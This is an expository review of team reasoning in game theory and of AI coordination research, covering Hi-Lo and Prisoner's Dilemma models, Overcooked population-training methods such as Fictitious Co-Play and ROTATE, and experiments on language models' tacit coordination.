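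Bacharach assumes that anyone who adopts the "we" frame also acquires a value of ω, and that everyone in the frame has the same value. He hoped to explain this value by features of the game, and suggested in 1999 that it might rise with the "harmony of interest" between the players. Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, describes how the economists Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo made this idea precise. They calculate the correlation between the two players' payoffs across a game's outcomes, and expect more team reasoning where it is higher. In Hi-Lo the correlation is always 1, whether high pays ten times as much as low or only slightly more.

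Smerilli shows that this measure can miss whether a game has a conflict for team reasoning to resolve. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 for joint cooperation and 2 for joint defection, and pays 4 to a lone defector and 1 to a lone cooperator, the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.8. If the lone cooperator gets the 4 and the lone defector gets the 1, the correlation is still −0.8 because the pairs of payoffs are the same. But this second game has no conflict to resolve, because cooperating pays each player more whatever the other does.

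In 2012 David Butler tested Bacharach's model in two experiments with dozens of two-player games. The players' choices were consistent with team reasoning, but the value of ω he calculated for each game did not predict the proportion of players who made those choices.

A type-based agent has no frame that could supply ω, the probability that its partner team reasons, so its designer has to give it a prior. She could base the prior on a record of earlier partners' choices, but the record wouldn't include their reasoning. If 96 of 100 partners chose high in Hi-Lo, she knows that the agent should choose high with the next one, but not whether ω is 0.96 or 0.1.

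### Players who switch between "I" and "we"

Smerilli derives the frequency of team reasoning from the temptations in a game. A player who has settled on what is best for "us" may switch to thinking as "I" if she notices that she would gain by breaking away, and once she has settled on what is best for herself, she may switch back if she notices that the pair could do better together. If the first switch has probability p and the second probability q at each step of her deliberation, then in the long run she spends a share q/(p + q) of her time thinking as "we".

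Smerilli makes q proportional to the pair's gain from leaving the individual solution, and p proportional to the players' individual gains from leaving the joint one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 4 and 1, the pair's average payoff rises by 1 if both move from defection to cooperation, and a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator. Smerilli gives the share as one half, close to the rate of cooperation in experiments. This is correct if p depends on the average of the two players' gains from defecting, but if p depends on their sum, as in her other worked example, the share is one third.

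In Hi-Lo, a player who has settled on high has no reason to switch, whether she reasons as an individual or as part of a team. A player who has settled on low as an individual will see that the pair could do better, which pushes her towards team reasoning. People should therefore end up choosing high, although some may do so without ever reasoning as a team.

If Smerilli is right, ω depends on the game as well as the person, so an agent can't carry a value from Hi-Lo into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A partner's value may also go out of date. Suppose people switch from one round to the next as well as within a single decision, and that p and q are both 0.1 per round. A partner who is team reasoning now will be doing so in the next round with probability 0.9, but ten rounds from now with probability only 0.55. An agent that gives all its evidence equal weight, as HBA does with its ordinary posterior,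 would be too sure of how its partner is reasoning now.

Smerilli leaves unreliable partners out of her model to keep it simple. If they are included, ω can have no stable value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with team payoffs of 8, 5 and 6, adding the two temptations gives a share of one third, below the one half that circumspect team reasoners need to cooperate. Their best protocol is then for both to defect. No individual is tempted to leave that protocol, so anyone who starts to think as "we" continues to do so, and ω rises towards 1. Cooperation then becomes the best protocol, the temptation to defect returns, and ω falls again.

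### What a partner's choices reveal

In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner chooses high. So does someone who always chooses high out of habit, and so does someone who assumes that the partner picks at random and chooses the best response. Suppose an agent gives these three types prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and gives the remaining 0.2 to a partner who picks at random. After the partner chooses high five times, the probability of the random type is below 1 per cent and that of the team reasoner is just under 0.5. Further highs will never raise it above 0.5, because the other two types also always choose high.

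Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is much better evidence, because someone who best-responds to a random partner defects. If team reasoners cooperate 95 per cent of the time and everyone else 5 per cent, a single act of cooperation makes the odds that the partner team reasons 19 times higher. Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, call it "an unambiguous sign", which is true in their simulation, where only team reasoners cooperate. Among people it is more ambiguous, because someone who plays tit-for-tat may cooperate for her own long-term benefit, and someone who cares about the total payoff may cooperate if doing so raises the total even when the other player defects.

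Defection is weaker evidence, because a circumspect team reasoner also defects when its ω is below the threshold. If all the team reasoners in a population start below it, they all defect, and none of them produces the evidence that could raise anyone's ω.

Often an agent doesn't need to know how its partner reasons. If Bob has chosen high in fifty rounds of Hi-Lo, Ann should choose high in the next one, whichever of the three explanations of his behaviour is correct. The explanations imply different choices when something changes. If the payoffs of the two options are swapped, Bob will stay with the old option if he chose it from habit, but he will switch if either of the other explanations is correct.

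The fallen cyclist example distinguishes the remaining two. An ambulance is worth 10, Bob's first aid is worth 4, and a second call adds nothing. If Bob assumes that Ann is equally likely to call or do nothing, he expects 10 from calling and 4 + 5 = 9 from treating the cyclist, so he calls. If he is confident that both of them are team reasoning, he leaves the call to Ann and treats the cyclist, for a total of 14. Ann could not have learned which to expect from fifty rounds of Hi-Lo.

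### Experiments that separate the explanations

The main rival to team reasoning is *cognitive hierarchy theory*. Like the closely related level-k theory, it assumes that players reason through a limited number of steps of best response. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and picks at random or takes whatever stands out to her. A level-1 player responds as well as possible to level 0, and players at higher levels respond to the levels below them. No player considers that her partner may think further ahead than she does.

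Bardsley and colleagues tested the version in which level-0 players pick whatever stands out. They gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options and asked them to pick one, to guess what a partner had picked, or to choose the same one as a partner. If people coordinate by working up from what stands out, their coordinating choices should be close to their guesses. Team reasoners would look for a rule that leads both players to the same option, even one that nobody would pick for its own sake.

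*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) reuses these lists and reports average scores for the original participants. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn people chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, so they had some way to agree beyond relying on their guesses. In Nottingham the scores were 1.98 and 2.18, which leaves much less for team reasoning to explain. One Nottingham list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A team looking for the odd one out would choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, but people mostly chose Florida, both when guessing and when coordinating.

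This left the other version of the theory, in which level 0 picks at random. Bardsley and Ule point out that the classic games can't rule it out, because its predictions depend on how players group the options. For example, two players choose from a list of three tens and a nine. They get the number they chose if they match, but they can't tell the tens apart. Most people choose the nine, as a team should, since two players who both aim for a ten match only one time in three. Against a partner who picks one of the four at random, a ten is worth 2.5 on average and the nine 2.25. If the partner picks at random between "a ten" and "the nine", a ten is worth 1.67 and the nine 4.5. Someone responding to a random partner could therefore choose either.

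To get a clear difference, Bardsley and Ule used a game described by the economist Herbert Gintis. Each player names a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger of the two. The pair does best if both name 10. Against a partner who picks at random, a player who names 10 loses 8 on average, while a player who names 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest average loss possible.

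Of 44 people in Amsterdam who played this game with another person, 28 (64 per cent) chose 10 and three chose 2 or 3. When the same people played with a computer that they knew picked its number at random, only six chose 10. The most common choice was then 1, which does slightly worse than 2, so people weren't good at responding to a random partner.

In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule changed the payoffs so that the best number was 7, 8 or 5, depending on the game, and people had to do some arithmetic to find it. The change also tested whether people had chosen 10 just because it is a prominent number. The best number was again the most common choice, made by 14 of 30 people in the first game, 14 of 28 in the second and 16 of 32 in the third. When the same people learned that a computer would choose the best number on the other person's behalf, 17, 12 and 15 of them chose it. The total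 was 44 of 90 in both conditions, which suggests that many who missed the best number had got the arithmetic wrong rather than doubted their partners. Some people did seem to doubt their partners, since 26 of the 35 who changed their number between conditions chose the lower one when playing with a person.

These tests used the simple theory, in which everyone chooses the best number, but circumspect team reasoners would often choose a lower one. In Gintis's game, if people outside T pick at random, the best protocol is for both players to say 4 when ω is 0.25, 6 when it is 0.4, and 10 only when it is above about 0.58. So some of the 16 people who did not choose 10 may have been team reasoners with a low ω. But a single shared ω can't explain a spread of answers, so they would also have had to disagree about its value.

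Team reasoning has predicted choices less well when the players' interests differ. In 2014, Colman, Briony Pulford and Catherine Lawrence published two experiments with larger games in which no outcome was best for both players. Most of the games had unequal payoffs. Level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, especially when each player had four options. Team reasoning did well in games of both sizes, and *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, in which a player chooses as if her partner could foresee her choice and respond to it, did well in the smaller ones. The researchers concluded that each mode of reasoning played some part.

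Smerilli, Marco Faillo and Robert Sugden also found mixed evidence when they compared team reasoning with level-k theory. Team reasoning failed when it recommended an outcome that was worse for both players than another outcome and no more equal. It can recommend such an outcome when players can't tell the better ones apart, as with the nine and the three tens. An agent that meets people would therefore need a different prior for each kind of game, and the 64 per cent from Gintis's game is a poor guide to other games.

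### Language models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists. They ran each model 90 times per question, using three random orders of the options. The table compares people with two families of open models under the same three instructions.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
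| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people at coordinating, but they also agree with one another when they aren't asked to. People's scores rise by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham between picking and coordinating, while the models' scores rise by between 0.15 and 0.29. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar default choices, which is unsurprising when the answers come from repeated runs of a few related models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people did clearly better than the models in Nottingham.

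Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did not improve its coordination either, and sometimes made it worse. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, which was a poor way to coordinate because the lists were in different orders. Models often explained this choice by saying that another model would probably do the same.

That explanation fits level-1 reasoning, with "takes the first option" as the level-0 habit. It also fits team reasoning by a model that assumes its partner has the same list, since "both take the first" would then be an excellent plan. The experiment was not designed to distinguish the two, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Gintis's game would be a better test, preferably with new payoffs in case the published version was in the models' training data.

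Aharon and colleagues found that it helped to tell the models that they and their partner came from the same city as the original participants. With this prompt, the models answered a Nottingham question about times of the week with Saturday night almost every time, as most people had when coordinating. This shows that models can use a description of their partner, which is useful to a designer but doesn't tell her how they reason. Without the prompt, mixing answers from gpt-oss-120B with people's answers lowered the coordination score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The detailed scores come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

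For an agent working with such a model, the probability that the model takes the first option listed may be more useful than any value of ω.

### Learning which ω pays

Noichl and Marx let simulated agents learn ω. They placed 100 agents on a grid, where each played repeatedly with its neighbours. Some were team reasoners, and the others, which they call classical agents, learned nothing from earlier rounds. Classical agents defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and randomised in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone.

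With these partners, a team reasoner in the simulation cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma once ω passes about one third (Noichl and Marx also give the figure as 0.3), and settles on high in Hi-Lo once ω passes one half. The Hi-Lo threshold probably marks the value at which one of the game's equilibria disappears, as Noichl and Marx say in one place. Elsewhere they explain it by the risk of meeting a partner who plays randomly, but against a partner who picks either option with equal probability, high is the better choice at any ω.

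Partners' choices in Hi-Lo reveal so little that the team reasoners treat ω as a setting and learn which value earns them the most, instead of trying to estimate its true value. Each agent does this by Bayesian optimisation. It keeps a statistical model of its earnings at different values of ω, and at every step it either uses the best value so far or tries another that looks promising. The model includes only the last 12 steps, so an agent can return to a value that once did badly. Agents don't know which neighbour they played in which round, so they can't easily reward or punish a particular one.

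This is a practical solution, but it changes what ω means. Bacharach's team reasoner wants the team payoff to be as large as possible, whereas these agents adjust ω according to their own earnings. An agent whose neighbours exploit it will learn a low ω even if its cooperation is good for the pair. If an agent uses one ω for every game, any value high enough for it to settle on high in Hi-Lo also makes it cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can't coordinate with its neighbours in one game while protecting itself from them in the other.

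Team reasoners earned more than classical agents when most of the games were Hi-Lo or Stag Hunt. They earned less when there were more Prisoner's Dilemmas, because classical agents could defect against them without facing the same risk. Total earnings rose with the number of team reasoners.

But classical agents are a weak comparison for coordination, since they randomise in Hi-Lo and real people hardly ever do. Noichl and Marx therefore reran the simulation with individual reasoners who also learned ω and used it to predict what team reasoners would do. These agents behaved exactly like team reasoners in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt but still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the team reasoners' advantage disappeared. Everyone still earned more on average when there were more team reasoners, as long as some of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

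An agent can therefore do well in coordination games without team reasoning, if enough of its partners team reason and it can learn to predict them. Whether team reasoning would survive in such a population depends on how selection works. Noichl and Marx expect it to die out if agents have to earn more than their neighbours, but think it could spread if they only have to reach a fixed level of earnings.

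### Watching and testing

An agent can often learn about its partner without giving up any payoff. If Bob follows a fixed rule and Ann sees each choice he makes, as in the Hi-Lo example with three types, she gets the same evidence whatever she does. She should therefore take the action with the highest immediate expected payoff.

This argument assumes that she sees his choice. If she sees only her payoff, she can still work out what he chose when there are two options. When there are three and they fail to match, he could have chosen either of the other two, and she may have to try different options to find out what he does.

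If Bob reacts to what Ann does, as the copier did, she has a real decision about whether to test him. Suppose they have settled on low in the 2/1 game, with n rounds left. With probability ω, Bob is a team reasoner who doubted Ann and will always choose high once he has seen her choose it. Otherwise he always chooses low. Ann can test him as she could have tested the copier, by choosing high twice and then staying with whatever he chose the second time. Her expected gain over staying with low is ωn − 2. With ten rounds left, the test is worthwhile if ω is above 0.2. With three rounds left, ω has to be above two thirds, and with two the test is never worthwhile.

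If ω is below one third, Ann gains more on average from a different test. She can choose high once, go back to low in the second round, and watch what Bob does. With ten rounds left and an ω of 0.25, this gains her 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for choosing high twice.

Passing the test shows that Bob will follow Ann in choosing high, but someone who just copies her would pass too. Ann could learn more from a task in which the best plan gives them different jobs. If she calls the ambulance, someone who copies her will also call, while a team reasoner with a first-aider's badge will treat the cyclist.

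Testing a partner can also change how the partner behaves. Suppose Ann and Bob are both cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 10, 6 and 0, and Ann defects once to see whether he would cooperate regardless. If Bob learns ω from her actions, her defection is evidence that she is outside T and may lower his estimate of ω below one half. She gains 2 in that round, then loses 2 in every round in which they both defect. If Ann is a team reasoner, the test is also pointless, because she would go on cooperating whether or not Bob's cooperation was conditional.

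## Training against a varied population of partners

Working out whether to test a partner is manageable in ten rounds of Hi-Lo, but not in a game with thousands of positions. It also requires a list of types, either written by hand or, as in PLASTIC, learned from earlier teams. An agent can avoid both the calculation and the list by practising with a *partner population*, a set of simulated partners created by its designers. It plays many games with partners drawn from this population, without knowing which one it has. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to earn more reward, gradually shapes the agent's *policy*, the rule that determines its next action from what it has seen so far.

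### The population as a prior

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, write down the goal that most training of this kind shares. With one partner it is to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ × V(πᵢ, σ)

Here πᵢ is a partner in the population, wᵢ is the share of training games that the agent plays with it, σ is the agent's policy, and V is the expected total payoff when the two play together. Usually every partner is equally likely. In *ROTATE*, a partner's choice depends only on the current state of the game. The agent's choice can depend on everything that has happened, because the agent can tell partners apart only by what they have done.

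The formula doesn't mention beliefs, yet the policy that maximises it acts as if it held beliefs and updated them by Bayes' rule. Take any history h. The chance that a training game is with partner i and reaches h is

wᵢ × (chance of partner i's actions in h) × (chance of the agent's own actions in h) × (chance of everything else in h)

The last two factors are the same for every partner, so they cancel when we calculate the share of games reaching h that are with partner i. That share is wᵢ times the chance of that partner's actions, divided by the sum of the same product over the whole population. This is HBA's posterior, with wᵢ as the prior. The average payoff that follows h in training is therefore what a Bayesian with that prior would expect, and a policy has the best overall average only if it plays optimally after every history it reaches. Such a policy is the *Bayes-optimal* reply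 to the population.

In the Hi-Lo example with three types, trial and error leads to the same reply as HBA. Suppose the training population contains those types in proportion to their priors. In 1,000 training games, about 455 partners open with low, and about 108 of those choose high in the next round. After an opening low, the agent therefore averages 0.48 if it tries high and 0.76 if it tries low. HBA calculates the same two figures from its posterior, but the trained agent learns to reply with low without calculating any probabilities.

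Training also fixes HBA's failure to plan for what it might learn. In the copier game, HBA never tried high, although doing so would have earned more on average. A training score covers the whole game, including the rounds after an early high has revealed that the partner is a copier, so a policy that tries high early scores better on average.

The agent uses its memory in place of the posterior. It is usually a *recurrent* neural network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. Those numbers needn't be probabilities, as long as they contain enough information to pick the right action. Suppose half the population always chooses high, the other half always chooses low, and a game lasts ten rounds. An agent with memory can open with high and then match its partner, which earns 20 with one half and 9 with the other, or 14.5 on average. An agent that treats every round as the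 first can do no better than always choosing high, which earns 10 on average.

All this describes the best possible policy, and a trained one may fall short. For it to match, training has to run long enough and not settle on a mediocre policy, which is hard to check in a large game. The agent's memory has to keep whatever matters from a long history. Most important, later partners have to resemble the training partners in what they do and in how common each kind is, because the training population acts as the agent's prior, even if the designers never thought of it as one.

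### Fictitious Co-Play

The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Training with such copies, called *self-play*, has produced very strong programs for competitive games. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* why it does less well in cooperative games. A competitor always gains by finding a new way to exploit its opponent, so both players keep meeting new behaviour. Once two cooperators find a convention that works, they have no reason to leave it, so they never see any other.

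Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They make soup, dish it up and deliver it, and both get the same reward. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a test of cooperation with people. They found that self-play agents did poorly with human partners, and that agents did better if they trained with a model that imitated recorded human play.

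In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that does not need the recordings. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved three versions, or *checkpoints*, of each agent: the untrained network, the network at half its final score, and the finished network. They then trained a new agent with a recurrent memory alongside this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

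This pool is a rather odd prior, because if all 96 partners are equally likely, the agent expects one in three to be an untrained network. But the early checkpoints turned out to matter more than anything else. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners outside the pool.

| Partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
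| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Skilled self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last row is unsurprising, since only the full pool contains untrained agents. The first row is more informative. Training with clumsy partners more than doubled the score with a model of a human, which suggests that the agents had lacked practice with mistakes and delays more than with other conventions.

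Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with self-play agents or with agents trained on a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. It also moved more than the others in most kitchens, which suggests it got stuck behind its partner less often. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". Strouse and colleagues warned that covering enough strategies in a more complicated game might require an unrealistically large pool of training partners.

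### Making the partners different

Different random starting points don't guarantee different behaviour, so later researchers rewarded partners for being unlike one another. Wang, Nativi and colleagues list several such rewards, including one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and others based on the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's behaviour.

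Partners can behave differently without giving the agent anything new to learn. In Hi-Lo, for example, high is the best reply both to a partner who always chooses high and to one who chooses it 60 per cent of the time. Another group of methods therefore aims to produce partners who need different replies, by training them to score well with their own teammates and badly with everyone else's. A pair that always chooses high and a pair that always chooses low meet this goal, since a player from one pair gets nothing with a player from the other.

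But a partner can also score badly with strangers by ruining the game on purpose. It might learn to open with a harmless move that only its own teammate answers correctly, and stop cooperating with anyone who answers wrongly. Such a partner counts as very different from the rest, but the agent learns little from it, because nothing the agent does after a wrong answer will help.

### Average return and worst regret

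Wang, Nativi and colleagues choose partners by looking for the agent's weaknesses. They define the agent's *cooperative regret* with a partner as

V(π, BR(π)) − V(π, σ)

where BR(π) is the best response to partner π. It is the payoff that the best possible teammate would get with this partner, minus the payoff that the agent gets. The agent's policy doesn't affect the first term, so minimising average regret over a fixed population is the same as maximising average return. The two goals differ only if the agent minimises its *largest* regret, which is called minimax regret.

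A single round of Hi-Lo shows the difference. Suppose some partners always choose high and the rest always choose low, and the agent chooses high with probability x. Its regret is 2 − 2x with the first kind and x with the second. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at x = ⅔, so the minimax agent chooses high two times in three and has a regret of two thirds with either partner. This protects it against the worst case but can lower its average earnings. If nine partners in ten choose low, always choosing low earns 0.9 on average, while the minimax agent earns 0.43. Its mixture would be a best response only if exactly one partner in three chose high, because high and low would then earn the same on average.

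No policy gets rid of this regret, because the agent can't match both kinds of partner in one round. Minimax regret is attractive when the designer doesn't know which partners are common, but it doesn't use that information when she has it.

*ROTATE* combines the two approaches. Its designers repeatedly train a new partner to maximise the current agent's regret, add it to the population, and train the agent again with partners drawn uniformly from the whole population. Regret only determines which partners join the population. The agent still maximises an average, so the argument about Bayes' rule still applies. Wang, Nativi and colleagues avoided training the agent mainly on its worst partners, since training might then concentrate on partners with whom some regret is inevitable.

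Left to itself, this process would breed saboteurs, because a partner who wrecks the game with the agent and plays well with its own teammate causes enormous regret. Wang, Nativi and colleagues therefore add a bonus for competence, equal to λ (lambda) times what the partner achieves with its best response. They prove that when regret and the bonus are both measured from the start of the game, the resulting partner's score with its best response is at least

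λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min

R_max is the highest score that any partner could reach with its best response, and R_min is the lowest that any partner could get with the agent. When λ is 3, the guarantee is three quarters of the way from R_min to R_max.

This guarantee still leaves a loophole. *ROTATE* describes a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A teammate who keeps clear never triggers the stop, so the robot counts as competent when measured from the start of the game, even though it is useless to anyone who gets too close once. *ROTATE* therefore also measures regret and competence from positions that come up during training.

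*ROTATE* tests this in a five-round matching game with an extra action that takes a point from each player and ends the game. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to take the destructive action in over a third of the 341 positions where they could act. *ROTATE*'s partners almost never took it.

The main experiments covered level-based foraging and five Overcooked kitchens. In each task, the agents were tested with 9 to 13 partners they had not met in training, some of them written by hand. *ROTATE* had a higher average score than all six other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, in five of the six tasks. The exception was a kitchen where each cook can do the whole job alone, so there was little to coordinate.

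Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with evaluation partners trained by self-play, as its own training partners were. This is expected if the training population acts as a prior, and it is a reason to be careful with any ranking of methods, because a different mix of evaluation partners could change the order. More cooperative training partners weren't always better. In the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, the agent did best with strangers when the competence bonus was moderate, whereas in foraging a larger bonus kept helping.

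### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that much of an agent's trouble with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked comes from reaching situations it never saw in training, rather than from differing conventions. For example, a partner may leave a plate on an unexpected counter or arrive a moment late.

They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own two bulbs and lights the even-numbered one for one animal and the odd-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal. Any button works with any partner, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Yet agents trained by self-play failed with new partners, because Bob had seen only the bulbs for his own partner's favourite button. When Bob trained with an Alice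 who pressed buttons at random, he got a perfect score with every partner.

To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play. They then trained ten more in the same way, but started each game from a position that had come up when agents in the group played one another. The table shows average scores in the three kitchens where agents had trouble playing with unfamiliar partners.

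| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner, stranger | Varied starts: own partner, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214, 96 | 269, 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199, 138 | 200, 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163, 59 | 184, 140 |

The gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with strangers almost disappears in Forced Coordination. It falls from 118 to 71 points in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, so a fair amount remains unexplained. The starting positions also came from games between the agents that later met as strangers, so the agents may have learned something about one another's habits. Even so, no agent trained with a different partner, and scores with strangers more than doubled in two of the three kitchens. This casts doubt on how much we can learn about conventions from the early Overcooked results.

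Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which cooks see only what is near them, and sometimes only one can see which recipe to make. In some kitchens, a cook can give up points to press a button that shows both cooks the recipe. In others, they can only try a code, such as leaving an onion on the counter, and learn from the next delivery whether the partner understood it. The table shows scores with strangers. Cooks lose points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative. *Other-Play* shuffles the ingredients' identities during training so that agents can't build a code on arbitrary labels.

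| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal button, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Reveal button, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Code from feedback, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Code from feedback, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Showing by cooking, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Showing by cooking, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 194 with their own partners, so almost every method did badly here by comparison. Fictitious Co-Play did best in the first four kitchens and worst in the last two. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and think a larger one might help. The Fictitious Co-Play agents also scored only 22 to 95 with copies of themselves. They had learned to follow partners with fixed habits, and the population never included a partner who was also trying to follow.

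Unlike Fictitious Co-Play, which varies the partner, Cross-Environment Cooperation varies the kitchen. An agent trains only with itself, but in a new, randomly generated kitchen each time, out of about 10¹⁷ possible ones. Jha and colleagues first tested this method in a small game in which two players must move to different green squares. Self-play in one fixed version teaches a habit such as "red goes up", which fails when both players go up. Agents that trained with the squares in random places scored 0.931 with separately trained partners, in a version none of them had seen. A player who responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955.

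In Overcooked, each method trained for three billion steps and was tested in 100 new kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's behaviour partly random, scored zero in all of them. Both had trained in a single kitchen, so the comparison shows that varied partners alone don't prepare an agent for a new kitchen. It leaves open whether varied partners help when the training kitchens also vary, because no agent trained with both.

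The test with people was fairer to the older methods, because the 80 participants played in two kitchens where Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had trained and Cross-Environment Cooperation had not. Cross-Environment Cooperation's agents scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and lower than E3T. But people rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and the agents bumped into their human partners less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of the way is a general norm that works in nearly every kitchen. It may also lower scores, since an agent that gives way to a partner with a poor strategy supports that strategy.

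### Predicting the partner during the game

Jing, Li and colleagues object to population training altogether in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, a 2026 conference paper. They argue that it is tied to one task, so any change to the environment requires retraining, and that the trained agents can't adapt to new partners. Jha and colleagues' zeros support the first objection. The second is too strong for an agent with memory, which does adjust to its partner during a game, though not to a partner unlike any it trained with.

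Their own agent has no training phase. One language model reads examples of what the partner has done and predicts the partner's next action. Another predicts what will happen next in the game. For each action open to it, the agent uses these predictions to simulate ten futures, making random moves of its own after the first, and scores the action by the best of the ten. This resembles HBA, with the first model in place of the list of types.

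Using a model with only seven billion parameters, the agent generally did better in the five standard Overcooked kitchens than Fictitious Co-Play, two later population methods and three other language-model agents. It was tested with models of human players and with the competing agents as partners, but not with real people. The language model predicted the partner's action correctly 50 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 18 per cent for random guessing. Someone still has to write rules for each task that translate the game into text and back.

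Scoring an action by its best simulated future makes sense when the agent's own later moves are random, because a good action may be followed by bad ones. But it also assumes the partner will make the most favorable choice seen in simulation. Take one round of Hi-Lo with a partner who chooses high one time in ten. High is worth 0.2 on average and low 0.9. In ten simulations, the partner chooses high at least once with probability 0.65, in which case the agent scores high at 2 and picks it. With twenty simulations the probability rises to 0.88, so more simulations make the choice worse. Averaging over the partner's actions while taking the best of the agent's own would avoid this.

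### Training several members of the team

In all of these methods, the agent learns to fit in with partners one at a time. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead train a group that will be mixed with outsiders in varying numbers. In their example, a warehouse job needs three robots, some from company A and the rest from company B. Company A's designers control only their own robots and don't know how many will be on any given job. They want the policy for their robots that gives the best expected result over all the teams that might form.

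A small game shows why training one good player and copying it isn't enough. Each of three players names 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them names 1. Outsiders name 1 with probability one third. If a single controlled player names 1, the team wins when both outsiders name 0. If it names 0, the team wins when exactly one outsider names 1. Both events have probability 4/9, so training can't determine which number the controlled player should name.

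Now suppose the designers control two of the three players. If both are copies that name 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1 + 3p)/3, which peaks at 4/9 when p = ⅓. If one always names 0 and the other always names 1, the team wins whenever the outsider names 0, which is two thirds of the time. The designers can find this plan only by considering both players' actions together.

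Of the training goals described here, this one is the closest to circumspect team reasoning. The controlled players correspond to the members of T, their shared policy to the protocol, and the rule for forming teams to the probability distribution over who is in T. In a version of Hi-Lo where outsiders always choose low, suppose a share r of games pair two controlled players and the rest pair one with an outsider. Aiming for high has an expected payoff of 2r and aiming for low has a payoff of 1, so high is better when r is above one half. If each player is controlled with probability ω, independently of the other, and we leave out games with no controlled player, then r = ω/(2 − ω). This is above one half exactly when ω is above two thirds, which is Bacharach's ex ante threshold.

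For larger games, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues built an algorithm in which each controlled player has a recurrent network that learns to predict its teammates' observations and actions. Later in training, these predictions improved during a single game, so the memory was gathering information about the team. They tested the algorithm on a task in which three predators chase a prey and on four battles from the video game StarCraft II. It had a higher final score than their other methods in three of the five tasks. Copies of an agent trained as the only controlled player did well on only some tasks. With unfamiliar outsiders, the algorithm clearly beat a version without the predicting network in three tasks and was slightly better in the other two. But each method had only three training runs, and the same five learning algorithms produced both the familiar and the unfamiliar outsiders.

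### What a team reasoner would have to train with

An agent trained against a population of frozen partners learns a best response to that population. The partners' policies don't change with the agent's, so training compares the agent's policies against fixed partners, as HBA does with its types. If enough of the population chooses low in Hi-Lo, two agents trained on it will both choose low when they meet, just as two type-based agents can. A larger or more varied population may change which option they learn, but it doesn't lead either agent to reason about what the two of them should do together.

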